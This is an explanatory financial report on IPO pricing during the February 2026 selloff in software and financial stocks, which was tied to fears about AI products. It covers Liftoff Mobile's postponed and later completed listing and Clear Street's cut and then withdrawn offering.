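# Technology IPOs and the February 2026 AI Selloff

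## How share listings are priced, and the February 2026 selloff

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Several US IPOs ran into trouble in February 2026. Shares of software companies, and then of brokers and other financial firms, had fallen because investors feared that new artificial intelligence (AI) products would take business from these companies. Liftoff Mobile, which sells advertising technology for phone apps, postponed its IPO. Clear Street, a Wall Street broker, cut its offering and then withdrew it, and the Brazilian lender AGI (or Agibank) sold fewer shares than planned at a lower price. To judge how far AI fears explain these outcomes, readers need to know how banks price shares that have never traded and what else moved the market that month.

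### From filing to first trade

A company that wants to list hires investment banks, the underwriters, to manage and sell the offering. It then files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. SEC staff check the disclosure and often ask for changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains. A company may file its first drafts confidentially and publish them only when a sale is near.

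Marketing begins once the prospectus gives the number of shares and a price range, the low and high price per share at which the banks will offer the stock. The deal size is the number of shares multiplied by the price. An offer of 20 million shares at $16 to $18 is a $340 million deal at the midpoint of the range and a $360 million deal at the top, and news reports use both figures. The shares may be primary (new shares sold to raise money for the company) or secondary (existing shares sold by owners who keep the proceeds). Some prospectuses also name a cornerstone investor, a large investor interested in buying a stated amount at the final price.

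Executives and bankers then meet fund managers in a series of presentations called the road show. Fund managers reply with indications of interest, which state how many shares they want and at what price, and the banks compile these into an order book. The indications bind neither side, according to course material from the exam-training company Achievable, so a fund manager who asked for a million shares can later ask for none.

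When the SEC declares the registration effective, the banks recommend an offer price and the company decides. Buyers in the IPO pay this price, which can fall outside the range. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard statistics on US listings. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted 80 offerings in 2025 with a usable price range. Of these, 16% priced below the original range, 51% within it and 33% above it.

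Trading normally opens the next day. The first-day return is the change from the offer price to that day's closing price, and a stock is "above" or "below" its IPO when it trades above or below the offer price. Most individual investors never get the offer price, because underwriters place most of the shares with funds and wealthy clients. Underwriters may also buy shares in the first days to support the price. A lock-up agreement usually bars founders, employees and early investors from selling, typically for 180 days. The price may drop when the lock-up expires and many shares reach the market at once.

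A company can postpone or withdraw its offering at any point before pricing. Postponing delays the sale but leaves the filing active. Withdrawing cancels the filing, so the company has to submit a new one before it can try again.

### What buyers will pay

A private company has no market price, so banks and fund managers value it against similar listed businesses, called comparable companies. They usually compare EBITDA multiples. EBITDA is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of operating profit. The multiple is enterprise value (the value of the shares plus net debt) divided by EBITDA.

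Harbor Software, an invented company, has EBITDA of $110 million, net debt of $200 million and 100 million shares. Its owners plan to sell 20 million of those shares. All of them are secondary, so the sale leaves Harbor's debt unchanged. When the road show starts, comparable companies trade at 20 times EBITDA.

| | At launch | Comparable companies fall | Buyers also want a larger discount |
|---|---|---|---|
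| EBITDA multiple of comparable companies | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Enterprise value of Harbor | $2,200m | $1,650m | $1,650m |
| Value of its shares, after net debt | $2,000m | $1,450m | $1,450m |
| Value per share | $20.00 | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| Discount that buyers want | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Price they will pay | $17.00 | $12.33 | $10.88 |
| Proceeds from 20 million shares | $340m | $247m | $218m |

Harbor itself is unchanged between the first column and the last, but its peers' multiple has dropped by a quarter and the price buyers will pay has dropped by 36%. The price falls further partly because Harbor's debt stays the same while its enterprise value shrinks, so the shares absorb the whole loss, and partly because of the discount. Harbor's owners now have to accept a price far below their $16 to $18 range, sell fewer shares, or wait.

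Buyers want a discount because they can instead buy listed peers, which have a trading record and years of public accounts. Lowry and Schwert (2001), in *Biases in the IPO Pricing Process*, review a family of theories in which the more uncertain a company's value is, the more effort investors must put into learning about it, and the lower the price must be to compensate them. Volatility adds to the uncertainty. Fund managers commit to a price in the evening and own the stock the next morning, and if the peers are moving 5% or 10% a day, a 15% discount may disappear within two sessions.

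The road show still leaves uncertainty about what a company's shares are worth. Lowry, Officer and Schwert (2010), in *The Variability of IPO Initial Returns*, found that initial returns vary most among companies that are hard to value, and concluded that underwriters struggle to price them. Nearly a third of the initial returns in their study were negative, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. Although 2025 was a good year for new listings, Ritter found that 24% of them closed below the offer price on the first day.

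Lowry and Schwert found that changes in an offering's price between filing and sale reflect market movements both before and after the filing date. While Liftoff's offering was open, the multiple of its closest listed peer, AppLovin, fell from 40 to 29, according to *Software 'shitstorm' grounds Liftoff listing* (2026), a report in the capital markets trade magazine IFR.

When the discount is larger than it needed to be, bankers say the owners left money on the table. The amount is the first-day gain per share multiplied by the number of shares sold. If Harbor sells 20 million shares at $17 and the stock closes at $20, its owners have left $60 million. Figma, a design software company, priced its IPO at $33 in July 2025 and closed the first day at $115.50. On about 37 million shares, that left roughly $3 billion on the table, according to the law firm Olshan, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.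 The 90 US listings that Ritter tracked in 2025 raised $39 billion and left $13.1 billion on the table, with an average first-day return of 29%. The measure probably overstates the loss, because only the shares sold in the IPO can trade on the first day, and that scarcity can push the closing price above any price the company could have charged for the whole block.

Market value can also cause confusion because it depends on which shares are counted. At $17 a share, Harbor is worth $1.7 billion based on its 100 million outstanding shares. If employees hold options and similar rights to another 12 million, its fully diluted value is about $1.9 billion. Both figures are correct, and the gap is often wide at technology companies, which pay staff heavily in stock. Comparing one company's fully diluted value with another's value on outstanding shares makes the first look bigger than it is.

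### Hopes for 2026

At the end of January, IPO watchers expected a strong year. Matthew Kennedy, a strategist at the research firm Renaissance Capital, recalled in CFO Brew's *Software sell-off disrupts February IPOs* (2026) that things "did look pretty good" on January 30. EquipmentShare had gone public at a $6.7 billion valuation. But there were already some bad signs. Shares in BitGo, a crypto company, fell 19% within two days of its January 21 listing, and shares in PicPay, a Brazilian banking app, began to fall as the weeks went on.

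In the forecast that newspapers cited most, Goldman Sachs predicted 120 IPOs in 2026, raising a record $160 billion. The bank issued the note on Friday, February 6, not in January as is sometimes stated, and software shares had already been falling for more than a week. The $160 billion was the base case in a range from about $80 billion to almost $200 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026), a Reuters report. The total would depend largely on a few very large private companies. Three of them, the rocket maker SpaceX and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, were planning listings at discussed valuations of around $1 trillion or more each.

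The size of the increase this forecast implied depends on the figure used for 2025. Reuters wrote that proceeds would quadruple. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Strategists See US IPO Volume Surging From 2025 Levels* (2026) reported an increase of a little over threefold, using Bloomberg data that put 2025 at roughly $48 billion. The forecast total would have passed the $119 billion that Ritter records for 2021, the highest year in his series. The Goldman strategists, led by Ben Snider, regarded this as a return to normal after some thin years, since the total was only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market, compared with 0.3% in 2021. They based the forecast on a sound economy, confident chief executives, friendly monetary policy and rising share prices. They saw its main weakness in software companies, which made up about a quarter of the IPO backlog.

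### The selloff in dates

Software shares were already falling before any of the AI releases that the press later blamed. An exchange-traded fund of US software stocks lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore.

On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, a workplace assistant built on its Claude models. The plug-ins, listed in Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, cover sales, finance, marketing and other office functions. The one named Legal reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance. IFR dates the legal tools to the following Monday, February 2, but Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported the launch on January 30 and mentioned the legal plug-in. Later accounts from Reuters and ABC News also give the Friday date.

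The heavy selling came on Tuesday, February 3. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal information business, fell a record 16%, and London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell nearly 13%. Blue Owl, Ares and KKR, private lenders that finance software companies, each fell about 10%. By Wednesday the S&P 500 software and services index had lost nearly 13% in five sessions and was 26% below its October peak, according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). The S&P 500 as a whole had set a record that same week, so the selloff had not yet spread to the wider market.

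On Thursday, February 5, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, promoting it for financial research, among other uses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that shares of FactSet, a financial data company, fell 10%. The software index lost another 4.6% that day. Singh and Ahmed, writing for Reuters, put the loss since January 28 at about $1 trillion and counted seven falling sessions in a row, which means the decline began two days before the plug-ins came out. The plug-ins then made it much steeper.

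The next week the selling reached financial companies. Insurance shares fell on Monday, February 9, after the startup Insurify introduced an AI app. Wealth managers fell on Tuesday after Altruist, a private company that serves financial advisers, added a tax-planning tool to its AI platform. Charles Schwab closed down 7.4%, LPL Financial 8.3% and Raymond James 8.8%, while the S&P 500 slipped 0.3%, according to iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. It was each company's worst day since April 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). European wealth managers followed on Wednesday. Such large losses after a little-known startup released a tax tool suggest that investors were by then selling whole groups of companies at the first hint of an AI rival.

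A second drop came on Monday, February 23. The day before, the investment research firm Citrini Research and co-author Alap Shah had posted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have displaced white-collar workers, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is down 38% from its peak, and software companies default on their loans because customers build their own programs. The essay's opening lines, reprinted by the website OODA Loop, call it "a scenario, not a prediction." It spread widely over the weekend, and several stocks it mentioned fell sharply on Monday. The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%, according to *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026).

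Other news besides the essay could also explain the drop. President Trump had announced new 15% tariffs on the Saturday, and Anthropic had just released a tool that scans code for security flaws, which hurt CrowdStrike and its peers in particular. Choe (2026), in the Associated Press report of the day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, blamed the tariffs and AI competition for the 1% fall in the S&P 500 and did not mention Citrini. Share prices partly recovered on Tuesday. The second drop came too late to explain the three troubled offerings, because by then Liftoff had postponed, Clear Street had withdrawn and AGI had sold its shares.

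### The argument over software revenue

Most business software is sold by subscription, and many vendors charge per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the product. Investors saw several ways AI could reduce that income. Customers might use a tool like Claude to write their own software and cancel their subscriptions. New companies built around AI might offer the same service for less. Even customers who kept their subscriptions would need fewer seats if AI let them employ fewer people.

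This could lower share prices without reducing current profits. In the simplest valuation formula, a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate *g* is worth next year's cash flow divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return that investors require. If *r* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the company is worth 20 times next year's cash flow, and about 79% of that value comes from cash it will earn more than five years from now. If expected growth falls to 3.3%, the multiple falls to 15, the same drop that ruined Harbor's offering (treating EBITDA as cash). Most of the value in this example comes from the years beyond the usual three-to-five-year forecasts, and analysts told Reuters that AI had clouded the outlook for software companies in those years.

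The best reply at the time was about how large companies use software. Mark Murphy, who heads US software research at J.P. Morgan, called it an "illogical leap" to conclude from a set of personal productivity tools that every company would write and maintain replacements for its most critical systems. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted by Nolan, similarly said that Cowork and its plug-ins could disrupt individual tasks but could not replace the applications that run a company's main operations. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, that there was no real sign of corporations dropping their large vendors for programs written in-house with AI.

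The lack of cancellations in February 2026 was a strong argument against a collapse in software revenue that year, but it was weak evidence about later years, such as whether customers would renew contracts in 2030. Wick also conceded that layoffs at big customers were already reducing the number of software seats, and that many software companies had matured and slowed. Another complaint, unrelated to Claude, was that vendors paid employees heavily in stock, which dilutes other shareholders. So some of the fall in software shares was probably a repricing of older problems, triggered by the AI releases.

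Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a detailed reply to the Citrini essay. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the reply, in which Frank Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of AI at work was holding steady. Flight also argued that replacing office workers with AI on a large scale would raise the price of computing power until human labor was cheaper for some tasks. These are good arguments against mass unemployment, but they are less reassuring for software vendors, since companies may be hiring more engineers to build the programs they used to rent.

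A company in the middle of a road show needed buyers that week and could not wait for this argument to be settled. Toby Ogg, a J.P. Morgan analyst, reported that investors had little appetite to step in. The IPO market stayed open, however. *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (Smith, 2026) recorded seven listings in the week that Liftoff postponed, one of the busiest weeks in four years, and the industrial, food and furniture companies among them all traded up. Bill Smith, who runs Renaissance Capital, wrote that 2026 was turning from the year of the AI IPO into the year of the "AI-resistant IPO". His colleague Kennedy told CFO Brew that he is usually skeptical of companies that blame "market conditions" for a failed offering, but that he thought the explanation was true for Liftoff and Clear Street.

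## Liftoff Mobile: postponed in February, listed in June

Liftoff Mobile postponed its February listing after marketing its shares for only a week. It returned in June with almost the same business, the same lead banks and a lower price. Companies rarely offer the same shares twice within four months, so comparing the two sets of terms gives a rough estimate of what the selloff cost Liftoff and helps show whether its owners were right to wait.

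### The business and its debt

Liftoff, based in Redwood City, California, works on both sides of the market for ads inside phone apps. Developers who want more users pay Liftoff to advertise their app inside other apps. Developers who want to earn money from their app build Liftoff's code into it and sell ad space through Liftoff's auctions. Liftoff keeps a portion of what advertisers spend. It decides which users to bid for, and how much to bid, using predictions from Cortex, a neural network it developed in-house and introduced in late 2023. According to Liftoff's *Prospectus* for the June offering, more than 167,000 apps carried its code by March 2026, and through them it reached 1.4 billion people a day.

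Blackstone, the world's largest manager of alternative assets such as private companies and real estate, created Liftoff Mobile in 2021 by merging two businesses it owned, Liftoff and Vungle. General Atlantic, which invests in growing companies, bought a minority stake in 2025 in a deal that valued Liftoff Mobile at $4.3 billion, Basil (2026) reported for Reuters.

Liftoff's revenue grew 32% in 2025, to $685.7 million. Adjusted EBITDA, which also leaves out stock-based pay, deal costs and several smaller items, was $374.4 million, a margin of nearly 55%. After interest and other costs, Liftoff had a net loss of $23.1 million. It owed $1,855 million at the end of the year under credit agreements dating from the merger, and it paid $127 million in interest during 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The debt was about five times adjusted EBITDA. The main purpose of both offerings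 was to repay part of it.

### One week on the road

On January 29, Liftoff (2026) announced an offering of 25.4 million shares at $26 to $30 each, which would have raised $711 million at the midpoint and $762 million at the top of the range. The company would have sold all of these shares itself. The banks also expected an over-allotment option to buy another 3.81 million shares from existing shareholders at the offer price.

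Basil reported a valuation of up to $5.17 billion, based on outstanding shares at the top of the price range. The fully diluted value at the midpoint was $5.5 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile sets terms for $711 million IPO* (2026). At the midpoint price, the company expected to receive $672 million after fees and spend $526 million of it on debt, according to Quartr's *Liftoff Mobile (LFTO) Registration Filing summary* (2026).

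Investors cared more about the multiple of EBITDA. IFR put Liftoff's enterprise value at $6.6 billion, which is consistent with the fully diluted value plus about $1.1 billion of net debt left after the offering. That was 17.6 times 2025 EBITDA. AppLovin, the larger company that investors used as the main comparison, traded at 40 times EBITDA when the road show began, so Liftoff's discount was 56%. A week later AppLovin traded at 29 times, and the discount had shrunk to 39% even though Liftoff's revenue, profit and asking price had not changed.

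The last column of the table estimates the price at which Liftoff could have kept its original discount.

| | At launch | AppLovin falls, Liftoff's price stays | AppLovin falls, Liftoff's discount stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppLovin's EBITDA multiple | 40 | 29 | 29 |
| Liftoff's EBITDA multiple | 17.6 | 17.6 | 12.8 |
| Liftoff's discount | 56% | 39% | 56% |
| Liftoff's enterprise value | $6.6bn | $6.6bn | $4.8bn |
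| Price per share | $28 | $28 | about $18 |

As in the Harbor example, debt magnifies the loss. The enterprise value in the last column is 28% lower than at launch, but the share price is about 36% lower. The $18 estimate takes into account that a lower-priced offering would have raised less cash to repay debt.

These figures do not prove that $28 had become too expensive. Investors had reasons to value Liftoff below AppLovin, including its smaller size and its debt, so most of the original 56% gap was probably not a bargain. IFR still regarded the 39% discount as substantial. If AppLovin had settled at 29 times EBITDA, fund managers could have worked out a new price for Liftoff, and the banks could have cut the price range and gone ahead with the IPO.

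But AppLovin's shares did not stabilize, falling 20.7% between Monday, February 2, and Thursday, February 5. Unity, which makes software for game developers, fell 20.2%, and Trade Desk, another advertising technology company, fell 13.5%. The banks had set a wide price range for Liftoff to allow for disagreement about its value, but the top was only 15% above the bottom. With peers falling this fast, even a 39% discount gave buyers little assurance.

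The sales pitch also stopped working. A banker who advises on IPOs told IFR that Liftoff had first pitched itself as cheap compared with its peers. After those peers collapsed, the message became "we're actually not like those guys". Both claims may have been true, but the second undermined the first, which relied on investors valuing Liftoff by comparison with AppLovin.

There was a reasonable case that Liftoff was different. It does not charge by the seat, so one of the main fears about software revenue did not apply. A developer could use Claude to write a bidding program, but the program would lack Liftoff's connections to many thousands of apps and its data on what people buy in them. Liftoff even expected to gain from AI. It argued in its prospectus that generative AI was filling the app stores with new apps, making advertising more important, and that chatbots would start to carry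 ads.

Investors had grounds to doubt the company's case. If powerful prediction models become easier to build, Cortex may give Liftoff less of an advantage over its competitors. Liftoff also generally has no long-term agreements with its customers, who can move their budgets whenever another platform performs better. A senior software banker told IFR that advertising technology can combine growth with high margins but is not a repeatable business, because companies have to compete for the revenue every day. Liftoff's existing customers were spending 24% more than a year earlier, but it generally lacked the contracts that protect many software vendors, which weakened its case in a week when investors were questioning the durability of all software revenue.

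Liftoff's owners also had little reason to accept a low price. The company generated $163 million of cash from its operations in 2025, after paying interest, and the term loan it planned to reduce does not mature until 2032, according to InvestGame. It could therefore stay private. Blackstone and General Atlantic would also have kept most of their shares after the IPO, so a weak debut would have lowered the value of their remaining shares.

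Liftoff postponed the offering on the evening of February 5. The company cited market conditions and said that investors had shown strong interest, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Postpones IPO on Technology Selloff* (2026). The explanation is credible because Liftoff's peers fell sharply during the road show and its own results kept improving afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, its core advertising revenue rose 37% from a year earlier and its EBITDA margin reached 58%.

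### The odds of coming back

Liftoff withdrew its IPO filing on February 17, according to Renaissance Capital's *Mobile app adtech firm Liftoff Mobile officially withdraws $711 million IPO* (2026). It confidentially submitted a new filing the same day, according to Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile refiles for an estimated $700 million* (2026), published when that filing became public on April 17.

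Most companies that withdraw an IPO do not complete one later. BioSpace (2019) cited a study of IPOs withdrawn between 1999 and 2004, in which about 13% of the companies later completed an IPO, 36% raised money privately, 42% merged or sold themselves, and 11% went bankrupt. These figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so some companies probably fall into two groups. The study *Sell Or Die* reports that issuers withdraw about 30% of the IPOs they file in the United States, compared with 12% in Europe.

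The 13% figure is a poor guide to Liftoff's chances because the sample covers the dot-com collapse, when many of the companies were unprofitable and soon failed. Dunbar and Foerster (2008), in *Second time lucky?*, found that venture capital backing and the lead bank's reputation were key predictors of a return. Liftoff's lead banks were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Jefferies. Its owners were not venture capitalists, but they were also professional investors who would eventually want to sell their shares. Dunbar and Foerster also found that the possibility of returning affects the decision to withdraw. An owner who expects another chance in a few months can refuse a price that a company short of cash would have to accept.

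Lian and Wang (2009), in *Does the Market Incorporate Previous IPO Withdrawals When Pricing Second‐Time IPOs?*, found that companies returning after a withdrawn IPO sell at a significant discount to similar companies that list on their first attempt. Hiring different banks reduced the discount but did not remove it. Liftoff kept all three of its lead banks, which makes sense if everyone involved blamed the market for the postponement and not the bankers.

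### The June offering

Liftoff announced its new terms on May 29, offering 19 million shares at $20 to $22. The midpoint of the range and the number of shares were each a quarter lower than in January, which reduced the deal from $711 million to $399 million. The fully diluted value at the midpoint was now $3.9 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile sets terms for $399 million IPO* (2026).

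Demand was stronger than these terms implied. On June 3 Liftoff set the offer price at $23, above the range, and raised $437 million. Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Raises $437 Million in Revived IPO* (2026) put its market value at $3.83 billion and its enterprise value at $5.4 billion. Trading began on June 4 in an IPO market that had largely recovered. The shares opened 9% higher, according to Zawya's *Liftoff Mobile valued at $4.18bln as shares rise 9% in Nasdaq debut*. They closed at $28.45, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Rises 24% After $437 Million IPO* (2026). The banks then bought all the shares under their option, bringing the total sold to 21.85 million, according to *Liftoff Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026) by Simpson Thacher, Liftoff's law firm.

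Share prices from the two attempts are comparable even though Liftoff split its stock 1.3-for-1 at the time of the June offering. The January valuation of $5.17 billion implies about 147 million existing shares before the sale, and the June prospectus gives almost the same number after the split, so the January terms must already have accounted for the split.

| | First attempt (January and February) | Second attempt (May and June) |
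|---|---|---|
| Price range | $26–$30 | $20–$22 |
| Offer price | None; midpoint $28 | $23 |
| Shares offered by the company | 25.4m | 19m, plus 2.85m under the option |
| Option shares | 3.81m, secondary | 2.85m, primary |
| Gross proceeds to the company | $711m at the midpoint | $503m including the option |
| Proceeds after fees | $672m at the midpoint | $472m including the option |
| Planned debt repayment | $526m | $414m including the option |
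| Value on outstanding shares | $4.8bn at the midpoint | $3.8bn |
| Fully diluted value | $5.5bn at the midpoint | About $4.3bn |
| Enterprise value | $6.6bn | $5.4bn |
| Enterprise value divided by 2025 EBITDA | 17.6 | 14.4 |

Liftoff's offer price was $1 above the top of the new range but $3 below the bottom of the old one. The multiple had also fallen by more than the last row suggests, because Liftoff was earning more by June. Its adjusted EBITDA over the 12 months to March was $417 million, and $5.4 billion is 13 times that. In the earlier calculation, Liftoff would have needed a multiple of 12.8 to keep its original discount to AppLovin after the February fall, so investors in June were paying close to the post-selloff multiple for a company with higher profits. The wider market's recovery had allowed Liftoff to list but had not restored the January valuation. Some of the difference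 may also be the penalty for second attempts that Lian and Wang describe, though the two effects are hard to separate in a single case.

The shares gained $5.45 on the first day. By the usual measure, which multiplies that gain by the 19 million shares sold, the owners left $104 million on the table, or $119 million with the option. The 24% first-day return was still a little below the 2025 average of 29%.

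Liftoff's prospectus suggests that General Atlantic's investment had gained value by the June IPO, although a widely reported comparison implied a loss. Private Equity Wire's *Blackstone-backed Liftoff raises $437m in upsized US IPO* compared the $3.83 billion market value with the $4.3 billion at which General Atlantic had invested in 2025. The prospectus values the preferred stock from that investment at $415 million, and the stock converts into 24 million ordinary shares, or about $17 each. At that price, all of the existing shares would be worth roughly $2.5 billion, and adding about $1.7 billion of net debt brings the total close to $4.3 billion. The 2025 figure was therefore probably an enterprise value, and the comparable enterprise value in June was $5.4 billion. General Atlantic also took another 1.3 million shares in the offering.

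Liftoff used most of the money from its IPO, $418 million, to pay down loans, leaving long-term debt of $1.39 billion at the end of June, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Liftoff posts $220m revenue in first results since IPO*. By contrast, *From setback to comeback* (Chen, Sutton and Qi, 2017) found that companies returning to the IPO market typically spend more than first-time issuers on equipment and research, and make few acquisitions. Liftoff had less freedom to choose because about a third of its 2025 EBITDA went on interest.

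### Trading since June

Liftoff's early results were good, but its share price fell. In August the company reported second-quarter revenue of $219.5 million, above a forecast of $208 million, according to AP's *Liftoff* (2026). It made a small loss of $4.2 million, which it attributed to one-time charges connected with the IPO. FinancialContent's *Liftoff Mobile, Inc* page lists a closing price of $25.26 on August 12, but the shares were down to about $18.91 by the end of the month, according to InTickers' *Liftoff Mobile, Inc. (LFTO) Stock Analysis*.

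The company's outlook may be one reason for the shares' decline. Liftoff expected third-quarter revenue of $217 million to $222 million, almost no growth from the second quarter. Over the previous ten quarters, its core advertising revenue had grown by an average of more than 8% a quarter. The shares kept falling into the autumn, and on October 9 they traded at $15.31, a third below the offer price. Hupp (2026), in *Liftoff Mobile (NASDAQ:LFTO) Stock Price Down 5.2% After Analyst Downgrade*, linked that day's fall to the research firm BTIG, which had cut its price target from $35 to $27 but still recommended the stock.

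By then the market value of Liftoff's shares plus its net debt was only about 8 times its EBITDA for the 12 months to June. The shares had fallen more since the IPO than the fall that stopped the February offering, even though profits were rising. This fall is harder to blame on AI, because it didn't coincide with a product launch like February's Claude plug-ins or a sudden panic among software investors. General caution about whether Liftoff's revenue would last could also have caused it.

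Investor sentiment improved in November. AppLovin's shares rose about 30% on November 5 after it reported a record quarter (Moadel, 2026, *AppLovin Soars 30% on Record Quarter and Strong Outlook*). Liftoff closed at $18.71 on November 12, shortly before publishing its third-quarter results. Revenue was $237.5 million, up 32% from a year earlier and about $16 million above the top of its forecast. Net income was $86.7 million, compared with a loss of $5.7 million a year earlier. The shares rose 15% after hours, to $21.52 (Rijo, 2026, *Liftoff swings to $87m profit as US revenue climbs 62%*).

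Rijo also noted that a fall in Liftoff's own share price added about $15.8 million in accounting gains to pre-tax income, because it reduced the value of payments the company might have to make in stock. Adjusted EBITDA, which excludes such gains, still rose 45% to $144.9 million, so the business did improve.

The stock climbed further the next day, to $24.33, according to Bannon (2026) in *Liftoff Mobile (NASDAQ:LFTO) Sees Strong Trading Volume Following Strong Earnings*. That was 30% above the previous close and 6% above the offer price. The company had also raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $907 million and $912 million, from August's range of $870 million to $880 million.

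### What waiting cost

Liftoff sold 21.85 million shares at $23 in June. At $28, the midpoint of January's price range, the same shares would have raised $109 million more. That difference measures the cost of the delay only if buyers would still have paid $28 in the first week of February, and Liftoff's decision to postpone suggests that they would not have.

A more realistic alternative is a February sale at about $18, the price that would have kept the original discount to AppLovin. The same number of shares would then have raised $109 million less than they did in June. Liftoff may have gained even more than that by waiting, since investors facing daily falls of several percent would probably have wanted a larger discount.

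The delay also had smaller costs. Liftoff had planned to repay $526 million of debt in February. At an interest rate of about 7%, roughly what it paid in 2025, carrying that debt for another four months cost about $12 million. Liftoff also had to pay for parts of the legal and accounting work twice. Because the June deal was smaller, it repaid about $108 million less debt than planned, which adds about $7 million to its annual interest.

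Much of the saving came from profit growth. Liftoff's EBITDA over the latest 12 months rose by $42 million between the two offerings. At 12.8 times EBITDA, that increase is worth about $540 million, or nearly $3 of the $5 difference between $18 and $23. A company with flat profits would have gained much less by waiting for the same recovery, and one with shrinking profits might have done better to accept the low price in February.

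Blackstone sold none of its roughly 84 million shares in the IPO, so the offer price mattered less to it than the share price afterward. Its stake was worth $2.4 billion at the first day's close, $1.3 billion on October 9 and $2.0 billion on November 13. If Blackstone agreed to the usual 180-day lock-up, it has been free to sell since November 30.

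## Clear Street: cut by two-thirds, then withdrawn

Clear Street, a New York broker, tried to go public a week after Liftoff postponed its offering. On February 12 it cut the offering by 65%, then called it off a few hours later. AI fears probably explain less of Clear Street's trouble than of Liftoff's, though press reports grouped the two companies together as victims of those fears. Clear Street mainly lends money and handles trades, and its growth had slowed before the selloff began.

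### A broker that called itself a technology company

Clear Street started as a prime broker, a firm that holds hedge funds' securities, carries out their trades and lends them cash to buy more than they could afford alone. Prime brokers also lend shares to funds that want to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Clear Street is also a clearing firm. After two parties agree on a trade, a clearing firm makes sure the cash and securities change hands, and it bears the loss if its own customer cannot pay. Both businesses need a lot of capital.

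Chris Pento, Sachin Kumar and Uriel Cohen founded Clear Street in 2018. It won its first customers among small, new hedge funds that the big banks were dropping, according to IPO Candy's *DAT Question for Clear Street*, a research note from the day before the shares were due to price. The company earns most of its revenue from financing, on the cash and securities it lends to customers and borrows from them. The rest comes from commissions, clearing fees and investment banking, which it entered in 2023.

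In its January 20 IPO filing, Clear Street (2026) described itself as a "cloud-native financial infrastructure technology company". It argued that established brokers run on old systems, while it had built one ledger that records every trade and position in real time. In principle, a single system lets a broker add customers and markets without adding staff at the same rate. The technology label also mattered for the price, since investors usually pay more for a fast-growing technology company than for a lender.

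Like a typical broker, Clear Street had little capital relative to its assets. In September 2025 it had $72.7 billion of assets and $71.8 billion of liabilities, according to Quartr's *Clear Street Group (CSIG) Registration Filing summary*, so its capital was about $0.9 billion. The IPO as first planned would have raised $922 million after costs, roughly doubling that capital.

### The offering in dates

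In mid-January Clear Street closed a private funding round at a $12 billion valuation. The fund managers Baillie Gifford and SBI Holdings led the share purchase, and BlackRock was among the buyers of Clear Street's debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street Said to Close Pre-IPO Round at $12 Billion Value* (2026).

On February 4 Clear Street offered 23.8 million shares at $40 to $44. Funds managed by BlackRock (not Blackstone, which owns Liftoff) indicated interest in buying up to $200 million of the shares as cornerstone investor. The heaviest selling of software stocks had come the day before, so Clear Street and its banks apparently did not expect the selloff to affect a broker.

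The selloff reached brokers and wealth managers on Tuesday, February 10. The next day, Bloomberg reported that investors were resisting Clear Street's valuation, according to Basil and Srivastava at Reuters. On Thursday, February 12, the company cut the offering to 13 million shares at $26 to $28. The top of the new range was 30% below the bottom of the old one. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Clear Street Group Inc. SEC EDGAR Filings*, so only the pricing remained.

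Clear Street postponed the IPO that evening. A spokesperson blamed market conditions and said investors had shown strong interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Broker Clear Street Postpones IPO Citing Market Conditions* (2026). The company withdrew its filing on February 19.

News reports gave Clear Street's valuation as $11.8 billion or $13.3 billion before the cut, and $7.2 billion or $8.2 billion after it. The lower figure in each pair is the value of outstanding shares at the top of the price range. The higher one, from Renaissance Capital's *Capital markets platform Clear Street Group sets terms* (2026) and the firm's later notes, is the fully diluted value at the midpoint.

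| | Terms of February 4 | Terms of February 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | $40–$44 | $26–$28 |
| Shares offered | 23.8m | 13.0m |
| Deal size at the midpoint | $1,000m | $351m |
| Deal size at the top | $1,047m | $364m |
| Value on outstanding shares, top of range | $11.8bn | $7.2bn |
| Value on outstanding shares, midpoint (calculated) | $11.3bn | $6.9bn |
| Fully diluted value, midpoint | $13.3bn | $8.2bn |

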